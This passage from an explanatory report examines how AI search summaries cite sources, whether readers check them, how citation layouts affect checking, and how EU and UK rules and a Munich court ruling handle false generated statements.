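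A system is unlikely to detect every viewpoint missing from its answer, so the safest notes about gaps make a limited claim that readers can check, such as "The pages found also discuss the cost of new bus routes, which this answer leaves out." A note saying "This answer covers all sides" might persuade people to stop looking, even though they can't check it.

### Matching explanations to queries

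The experiments suggest different explanations for different kinds of search, though the evidence for some of these matches is thin.

| Query | Explanation to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | A passage that states the fact | In Kim and colleagues' experiment, relevant sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers |
| Comparing products by their measurements | Marks on doubtful numbers | Marks doubled accuracy in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had made them unusually reliable |
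| A summary of a long text | The full text, with relevant passages to speed up checking | Participants in Irons and colleagues' study missed more errors when a model explained the evidence |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | A supporting passage and a specific limitation, such as which patients a dose is for | People want to know when a chatbot is unsure, but nobody has tested this combination |
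| A disputed policy | A coverage note that takes account of the evidence for each view | Sharma and colleagues' results show the need, and Łajewska and Balog's small study gives some support |
| A matter of taste, such as the best Marvel film | A brief coverage note, or nothing | Some of Łajewska and Balog's workers considered sources irrelevant to such questions |

These matches mostly come from comparing separate experiments. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to see whether people examined some topics more carefully than others. Warren and colleagues have since compared three topics in one experiment. People trusted the medical answers least, but the researchers did not record whether anyone checked an answer.

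A search engine would also have to recognize which kind of query it had received. The query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" looks like an ordinary comparison, and a system that treated it as one might explain both sides without detecting that the word "control" came from a conspiracy theory.

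## Whether readers open the sources, and where explanations go on the page

A person who searches "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine" and gets a ranked list usually has to open a page to find the answer, so reading the source takes no extra effort. When the search engine generates an answer, opening the cited page is extra work, and most of the time it only confirms what the person has just read.

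That work is worth doing when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the cost of checking:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. The table applies the rule to two queries, using invented numbers, with L and c in minutes. The 10 percent chance of error is close to the 9 percent of AI Overviews that gave a wrong answer in Oumi's test.

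| | "What year did *Jaws* come out" | "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | 1 minute of embarrassment | 2,880 minutes (two days) of illness |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 0.1 minutes | 288 minutes |
| Cost of checking (c) | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

Minutes are a crude measure of illness, but the gap between the two queries is so large that a better measure would hardly matter. Checking the health answer is worth the time unless the chance of an error is below 1 in 576 (5 divided by 2,880).

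The rule assumes that a check always exposes an error. If a check exposes one only with probability d, the expected benefit falls to p × d × L. When the cited page repeats the mistake or is too technical for the reader to follow, d may be close to zero. In that case, opening the page isn't worthwhile even for a serious question.

Readers also have to guess p, the chance that an answer is wrong, and smooth text may lead them to guess too low. Someone who thinks the health answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong expects to lose only 2.9 minutes by trusting it, so they skip a five-minute check they should have made. Designers can help by making checks quicker or by giving readers better grounds for judging which answers need one.

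### An experiment that removed the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how AI Overviews affect clicks by removing the overviews for some people. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google and browsed with Chrome on a computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups and recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the space. It redirected all searches by the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

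*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports results that were revised in June. When overviews appeared, they reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 percent and increased zero-click searches by 34.5 percent. The trade publication PPC Land reports the underlying averages for searches that triggered an overview.

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
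|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without such a click | 73% | 54% |

This is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. Removing overviews changed neither the number of searches people made nor their clicks on advertisements. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan Agarwal and Sen registered the day before the experiment began, lists clicks as the first outcome, so they did not pick that measure after seeing the data.

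Overviews reduced clicks only when they came first on the page, which they usually did. In the April version of the results, removing a top-placed overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing a lower one made no difference (0.68 against 0.69). But moving overviews down the page might not bring the clicks back, because Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for queries where people want a particular website anyway.

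At the end of the two weeks, people with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings for overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. More than 95 percent of each group had noticed no change in their search results or weren't sure. Google, by contrast, says its generative features have made people more satisfied with Search. The survey could have missed a small benefit, because its questions were about Google as a whole and overviews appeared in only about 41 percent of searches. It also had no question about whether people had found correct answers.

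The AI Mode group clicked even less, averaging 0.36 clicks per search across all their searches, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. This was true even though a whole AI Mode conversation counted as one search, with all its clicks included. The group's satisfaction was also 1.14 points lower on a 5-point scale. But these people had to use AI Mode for every query, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar site. Many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around it, and those who stayed probably disliked it least. People who choose AI Mode for a suitable question may behave differently.

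### What earlier browsing records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports the first good data on clicks, from 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1 percent. When it had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with a summary (26 percent) than after one without (16 percent).

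Queries that trigger a summary differ from those that don't, so these gaps could reflect the questions people asked rather than the summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the data to allow for the wording of the query and each person's habits. The gaps remained, but the gap in clicks was narrower for longer queries, and the gap in ended sessions was much narrower for queries beginning with a question word. Agarwal and Sen's experiment has since confirmed the direction of the effect on clicks.

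The 1 percent figure is probably too low. Pew's researchers hadn't seen the overviews people saw in March, so they repeated the searches in April and counted a click only if the next page visited matched one of the first three sources in the new overview. Overviews rarely cite the same set of pages twice, so some people must have opened a cited page that was missing from the April overview. Chapekis and colleagues also note that on a phone, an overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

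Agarwal and Sen later wrote that about 8 percent of clicks in their experiment went to citations inside overviews. If this means 8 percent of the clicks on pages with an overview, people clicked a citation about 3 times per 100 overviews. If it means 8 percent of all clicks in the group with ordinary Google, they clicked one about 10 times per 100 overviews. Even at the higher rate, at least nine in ten overviews sent nobody to a cited page.

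Many searches ended without a click before overviews were common. According to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026), the share of US Google searches that ended without a click rose from 60.45 percent in 2024 to 68.01 percent in the first four months of 2026. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than half of the searches led to no outside website even when the extension removed the overview.

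### Why a missing click need not mean misplaced trust

Most of the clicks that overviews eliminated were probably not made to check an answer. People who saw only links clicked to find an answer that an overview would have given them. A person who reads that *Jaws* came out in 1975 and leaves has followed the rule. Readers can also check an answer without clicking, by glancing at the extracts below it or asking someone who knows.

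The April results don't clearly show that overviews reduced clicks more among people who trust AI more, which should have happened if trust were the main reason for the lost clicks. Removing overviews added 0.27 clicks per search for participants with high trust in AI-generated information and 0.19 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer between participants who were comfortable using AI tools (0.28) and those who were less comfortable (0.15). Comfortable users may rely on the tools too much, or they may know when the tools work.

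Overviews probably replaced both quick lookups and visits in which people would have read for a while and perhaps come across a warning that the overview left out. PPC Land describes three measures of what people did after clicking: whether they used the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None differed meaningfully between people with and without overviews. If overviews had mainly replaced quick lookups, the remaining visits should have been longer on average.

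Researchers can't identify misplaced trust from the experiment or the Pew data because neither recorded which unchecked answers were wrong or what people did with them.

### Who checks, and when

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer by controlling which answers were wrong. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people; the right answer was a tigress from Champawat and the wrong one was a mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for ordinary Google results or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

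Most people either always checked or never did. They most often checked using ordinary web pages rather than other AI tools. Eighty-two people opened at least one such page for each of the six questions, 54 did so for only some questions, and 63 never did. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to check, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

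Participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. Participants opened web pages more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, so they were trying to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, but not accurately enough to focus their checks on the errors. Every question paid the same 10 pence, so the stakes can't explain who checked.

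Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate. This is less surprising given that the researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict, so the chance that a check would expose an error (d in the rule) was unusually low. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools did answer more accurately, but they chose to use those tools and may have differed from the others in other ways.

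The most important finding for citation design is that the chatbot's links made up only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages participants opened, even though it was told to always provide links. People who doubted an answer evidently started a new search instead of following its citations. The search button made this easy, and a ranked list is even easier to reach from an overview.

These people checked far more than the public seems to. They knew the extension was tracking them, and their task was to find the right answer. The researchers report that most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

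### How chatbots display their references

The way systems present their sources may be part of why readers neglect them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compares nine AI systems as of July 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It sorts their designs along five dimensions and finds that most systems combined several options.

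| Dimension | Options, with the number of systems that used each |
|---|---|
| Where the references are | In the text (9), in a sidebar (6), in a footer (5), in a header (2) |
| Order relative to the answer | Within it (7), before it (2), after it (2) |
| Type of element | Button (6), dropdown list (5), tooltip (5), larger pop-up (4), card (3) |
| What the reader sees | Web address (8), icon (7), text (7), number (5) |
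| What the reader can do | Click (9), hover for a preview (7), highlight text to quote it (3) |

Twelve undergraduates then used all nine systems. The researchers asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate but did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking references, at about 22 percent and 12 percent. Average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

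A sample of twelve students is too small to show which design works best, and the students may have already known the answers to questions such as why leaves change color in the fall. But they mostly ignored the references even though their task was to judge accuracy. Seven of the nine systems already offered previews, so adding a preview is not enough to get people to look at the references.

### What Google changed in May 2026

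That month, Budaraju announced a Google redesign that made five changes to the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Each change could solve a different problem for readers.

| Change | What it could fix | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| More links beside the text they relate to | Readers have to guess which page goes with which sentence | The page may be long or may not support the sentence |
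| A preview on hover, on computers | Readers don't know where a link leads | The preview gives the site's name or the page's title, and not necessarily the evidence |
| A label on links from the reader's news subscriptions | Readers may hit a paywall or not know the publisher | A familiar newspaper can still fail to support the claim |
| Previews of forum posts and other first-hand accounts, with the name of the creator or community | Readers can't tell personal experience from reporting | A name doesn't show whether the person is right |
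| Suggested articles at the end of the answer | The answer covers only part of the topic | A satisfied reader may never get that far |

Links beside the text reduce the effort of checking (c in the rule) because the reader no longer has to match pages to sentences. In Google's example of a California bike trip, a link to a touring guide appears next to the bullet point about terrain.

Showing the names of first-hand sources could help readers estimate p without opening anything. If the satirical account's name had appeared beside the false claim about Jake Paul's win, some sports fans would have recognized it, though others might have taken it for a news outlet.

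Google says it added the hover previews because people may hesitate to click if they don't know where a link leads. It also reports that in early tests, people were significantly more likely to click links with the subscription label, but gives no figures. Google has not published evidence that the new links help people notice mistakes. Agarwal and Sen finished collecting their data in February, so their results can't show whether the redesign brought any clicks back.

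### Experiments on citation layout

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people researched a controversial topic with a chatbot and wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The other four groups saw the same details for each source (title, website and a short extract) in different layouts. The table gives the average number of times each person hovered over or clicked a source during a session of at least four questions.

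| Layout | When source details appear | Hovers | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | When the reader opens the list | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Hover card | When the pointer is on a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Footer | Always, below the answer | 26.7 | Between these two |
| Sidebar | Always, beside the sentence | 24.0 | Between these two |

The counts for the footer and sidebar are high partly because their cards are large, and a pointer often crosses a large card on its way to something else. The click counts are more reliable, and they average less than one per person in every layout. Hover cards produced the fewest clicks, perhaps because the extract told readers enough. If so, the extract was the only evidence they saw, and a misleading one would have gone uncorrected.

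When answers had few citations, people shown sources in a footer or sidebar reported learning less than people shown no sources. This gap shrank as citations increased and, based on the reported coefficients, would disappear at around 25 citations per session. The estimate is shaky because the analysis tested many outcomes and controlled for hovering and clicking, which the layout itself affects. The sidebar also made people agree more with the claims about their topic. The visible evidence may have informed them or merely impressed them.

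A second experiment, in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), used the same four layouts with 372 people but required each person to cite at least four sources. Hover cards let people check sources smoothly while they worked. As the number of citations grew, essays written with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence than essays written with the other layouts. A computer graded the essays, and participants had first watched a video on how to use their layout.

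The two experiments suggest a sidebar for someone writing a report and hover cards for someone who wants a quick look. Neither tested whether a layout helps people reject a wrong answer. Getting people to pay more attention may not be enough, since links made Li and Aral's participants pay more attention to the first answer, but a bad link in that answer did not significantly lower their trust overall.

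### One health question, laid out

Designers of a results page for the ibuprofen question can use these findings to decide what readers see at once, on hover and on request. Suppose the answer reads, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure medicines less effective. Ask a pharmacist before taking it." The system has found a health service's page that supports the first sentence, but the page covers only ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs.

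| When it appears | What the reader gets | Evidence for the choice | Cost in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Source and date: "Health service website, March 2026" | Juneja and colleagues' participants wanted familiar names and dates, and few people open the source | 5 words |
| At once | Supporting passage: "Medicines such as ibuprofen may reduce the effect of ACE inhibitors and can harm the kidneys." | Relevant sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though as links, not visible passages | 16 words |
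| At once | Limitation: "This page covers ACE inhibitors. The answer may differ for other blood pressure medicines." | Blanchard and colleagues found that specific descriptions of weaknesses worked better than general warnings | 14 words |
| On hover, or on tapping with a phone | The paragraph around the passage, with a link to the full page | Hover cards helped He and Liu's participants check sources as they worked | None until opened, but the card then covers part of the answer |
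| On request | The searches the system ran, the pages it found but did not use, and a ranked list for the same question | Many of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked with web pages, and hardly any used the chatbot's links | One button |

The supporting passage appears at once because a reader who has to hover or click will usually miss it. Here it also includes the risk to the kidneys, which the answer leaves out. The system should copy the passage word for word from the page, since the model could repeat its mistake in a paraphrase.

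The limitation also has to be visible, since someone who takes a different kind of drug has no reason to open the source if the question seems settled. This is the weakest choice in the table because the system must detect that "blood pressure medicine" covers several groups of drugs and that its source deals with only one before it can write the note. A wrong note could send readers looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

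Anything a reader needs for safety should be visible by default, because people can overlook features that show information only on request, as Juneja and colleagues' participants did with Google's and Bing's panels. The details available on request are for the minority who check everything. A list of the system's searches could show these readers, for instance, that it had looked only for "ibuprofen ACE inhibitors". The ranked list lets them look for pages that disagree with the answer, which they can't do with a link to a supporting page.

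The page leaves out a confidence percentage because the people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what such a number meant. It also leaves out a paragraph giving the model's reasons, because such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The three items that appear at once add 35 words to a 19-word answer. At 240 words a minute, they take about nine seconds to read, much less than the five minutes a full check would take or the 288 minutes at stake. On a phone, they may push the first ordinary link off the screen. For the *Jaws* query, the same additions wouldn't be worth the reading time because the expected loss from a wrong answer is only six seconds, so a link beside the year is enough.

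## Disclosure duties and ways to contest an answer

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a baker called Ana Reyes passed a hygiene inspection and that the bakery next door failed. A ranked list shows the report's headline and an extract, and if the report is wrong, the mistake is the newspaper's. A generated answer might read "Ana Reyes failed a hygiene inspection", with a link to the same report. The search company's system wrote that sentence, but the link makes it look like the newspaper's claim.

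The searcher, Reyes and the newspaper all have reason to complain. Much of the law they could turn to dates from when search engines mainly linked to other people's statements.

### Whose statement it is

A court in Munich dealt with a similar mix-up in 2026. An AI Overview had linked some publishers to an alleged scam involving subscription traps, poor customer service and content that stayed locked for paying customers. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the court found that nobody had accused these publishers of misconduct. The overview had confused them with other companies.

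A platform that only passes on third-party content is not liable unless someone has notified it of an obvious violation and it has failed to act (UTS, 2026). Google argued that it had not adopted the content in the overview as its own. The court disagreed, because Google's system evaluates the search results and summarizes them in its own words, which produces a new statement. According to ASIS International, the court also noted that only Google can correct the algorithm behind the overview.

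Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The German broadcaster DW reports that the court rejected this too, because readers could understand the overview without opening a link and saw no sign that it was unreliable. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, few overviews led anyone to open a cited page, which supports the court's reasoning.

The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Zeller's *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements* dates the ruling to May 28 and describes it as preliminary. Google has announced an appeal, so a higher court may reject the reasoning. Courts in other countries don't have to follow it.

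A court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in May 2025, in a case about a chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the chatbot's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the text as fact. The two cases involved different laws, and the journalist had chosen to consult a language model, while people see AI Overviews without asking for them.

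### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, which are the criteria that determine what a platform suggests or puts first (Article 27). The act defines search engines separately from platforms, so it is doubtful how far this article covers them. A 2019 EU regulation explicitly required search engines to publish their main ranking parameters. Those parameters can explain why the newspaper's report came first for a search on Reyes, but not how a model turned "passed" into "failed".

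The act's rules on systemic risk (Articles 34 and 35) fit generated answers better. They apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing. The companies that run them have to assess and reduce large-scale risks from their services, for example to elections, public health or fundamental rights. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, so the duty covers them. In March 2024, the European Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were handling the risks of generative AI in search, including false information. But one false sentence about a baker is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, and these articles don't give Reyes a right to a correction.

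Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency duties, has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market a grace period, now over, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the duties by paragraph, and three of them could matter for search.

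| Rule in force in December 2026 | Does it reach a generated search answer? | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27: publish ranking parameters | Doubtful, because it is addressed to platforms | How a service ranks content in general |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35: assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, on the largest search engines | What the company reports about risks across its service |
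| AI Act, Article 50(1): tell people they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious | Very likely for AI Mode; less clear for AI Overviews, where the user may only have typed a search | That they are dealing with AI |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it | Probably, since it covers text as well as images, audio and video | Nothing, without software that reads the mark |
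| AI Act, Article 50(4): disclose AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest | Unclear, because a search answer may not count as published text | That AI wrote the text |

The label "AI Overview" above an answer already tells readers most of what Article 50 would require them to be told. Google could label the sentence about Reyes and give it a machine-readable mark, and the sentence could still be false, because none of these duties requires Google to cite a source or check that the source supports the sentence.

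### What the UK requires of Google

The UK has rules specifically for generated answers in Google Search. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company's conduct. It used this power for the first time on June 3, 2026. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to:

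- take reasonable steps to attribute content in generated answers clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach it
- explain publicly how it does this, and how it ensures and measures the factuality of its answers
- let publishers withhold their pages from generated answers and from the training of the models behind them
- give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in generated answers
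- not penalize publishers who withhold content, for example by ranking them lower

The duties cover answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) gives Google until December 3, 2026, to comply, and three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages.

The attribution duty gives Google latitude to consider the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. Draft guidance from the regulator, the CMA, also referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. The final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dropped that phrase as ambiguous and acknowledged that such sources are technically hard to identify. Researchers have the same difficulty when they try to measure a page's influence by removing it. The final rule therefore doesn't settle whether a link must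 lead to a page that influenced the answer or just to one that agrees with it.

The regulator also dropped its proposal that Google publish factuality metrics, but Google has to explain how it measures the accuracy of its answers. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that Google should describe how it deals with errors and how publishers can identify inaccurate attributions.

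Google had published its page on attribution by November 24, nine days before the deadline. The topics Schwartz lists from the page closely match the regulator's demands.

To judge whether the attribution duty works, the CMA may count the links in generated answers or gather evidence on users' trust. Both measures could improve while citations stayed bad, since an invalid link hardly affected trust in Li and Aral's experiment. Checking a sample of citations against the cited pages would be a better test.

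### How a site can leave generated answers

In June 2026, Google began testing a setting in Search Console, its tool for site owners, that keeps a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. A small group of UK site owners got it first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that it reached all websites worldwide on August 31.

Google's *Search generative AI control* describes a setting that lets owners exclude their sites from generated answers. Sites are included by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in generated answers and stops using its pages as material for them, usually within a day or two. Owners can also exclude one part of a site, such as everything under a "business" folder. Excluding a site doesn't affect its position among the ordinary links. It also doesn't stop Google from training models on the pages; owners need the separate Google-Extended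 setting for that.

An excluded site gets no visitors from generated answers. Google also warns that these answers may still include similar content from other sites. If the newspaper opted out, the answer about Reyes could still repeat the mistake by drawing on other pages, but it would no longer include the newspaper's link, which could have shown readers the error.

### What the searcher, the baker and the newspaper can do

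The searcher can discover the mistake by opening the link. On its help page, Google also invites users to send feedback, which it says helps improve AI Overviews for everyone, but it doesn't promise the sender a reply or a correction. Some of the searchers Juneja and colleagues interviewed valued being able to object to a result, and a feedback button at least lets them do that.

Public complaints occasionally get a reply. In a case covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response*, Google blamed the website but thanked the person for flagging the problem and said its teams were looking into it. The article calls such replies rare and points out the irony of blaming a website when Google has claimed copyright protection for its search results.

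Reyes has more at stake. She should start by saving a copy of the answer, with the query, the date and the links, because a repeated search probably won't produce the same text. Next, she should read the cited page. If the newspaper had made the mistake, she could ask it for a correction, which might improve later answers. Here the newspaper is right, so only Google can fix the sentence.

She can then send Google feedback and a formal legal complaint that identifies the false statement. In the EU and the UK, data protection law also lets individuals ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The companies in the Munich case got an order against Google, which is much stronger than feedback but takes money and time to get. Even then, Google has to stop its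 system from making the same false claim in different words, which is harder than deleting a link.

The newspaper may not know that anything is wrong. Google's reports for site owners show which pages appeared in generated answers, in which countries and when, but not the queries or the text of the answers. When the reports became available worldwide, they also lacked data on clicks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*, although the CMA expects Google to provide it. An editor could see that the inspection report had appeared in an answer without knowing that the answer reversed its meaning.

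If a reader alerts the newspaper, it can follow the reporting steps on Google's attribution page or use the "thumbs down" button. Some publishers wanted a complaints process to request corrections. The CMA decided that this would be too burdensome because Google might have to act on complaints from a significant share of the billions of websites in its index. It argued that feedback helps Google refine its models and that a publisher who is still unhappy can withdraw the affected content. Publishers can also send comments to the CMA, but it does not offer to resolve individual cases.

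Withdrawing the report from generated answers is a poor substitute for a correction. The newspaper would lose its link in every answer that cited the report accurately, and answers might still describe Reyes as the baker who failed. Google told the regulator that removing individual pages wouldn't solve systemic attribution problems, because its answers vary from one search to the next.

### The case against fuller disclosure

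Google told the CMA that it already had good reason to attribute sources and get facts right, because users want reliable answers. It warned that having to credit every significant source could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones, which it said would make Search worse, damage trust and perhaps reduce clicks to publishers. It also objected that information about factuality would reveal sensitive details to competitors and would be useless to publishers, except for bad actors who wanted to game its systems. In *Annex 3* (2026), a submission on the CMA's separate proposal for fair ranking, Google said it already gives publishers abundant information about its ranking criteria.

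The worry about manipulation is reasonable. Thomas Germain's invented hot dog championship appeared in Google's answers within a day, and a detailed account of what makes the system cite a page would help people with worse motives. The EU's 2019 regulation lets search engines withhold information that would enable people to deceive consumers by manipulating results. The UK exception is broader. According to the CMA, Google may omit commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the regulator what it omitted and why. It can't withhold information merely because publishers might opt out after reading it.

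Manipulation is a much weaker reason to withhold an error rate. If Google reported that 5 percent of its citations failed to support their sentences (an invented figure), a site owner would learn nothing about how to get cited. The CMA instead dropped the metrics because Google alone would have to publish them and nobody could compare them with those of other services. It had also seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than its competitors. Both points are reasons to require the same test of every large search company, since comparable figures would show which services are more accurate.

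A list of the searches and pages behind an answer doesn't have to add clutter, because it can stay hidden until someone asks for it. Spammers might use the list to learn which phrases to target, so a search company might have to shorten or delay it. But it would let someone like Reyes see whether the system had confused her with the bakery next door or had found another page that made the same mistake.
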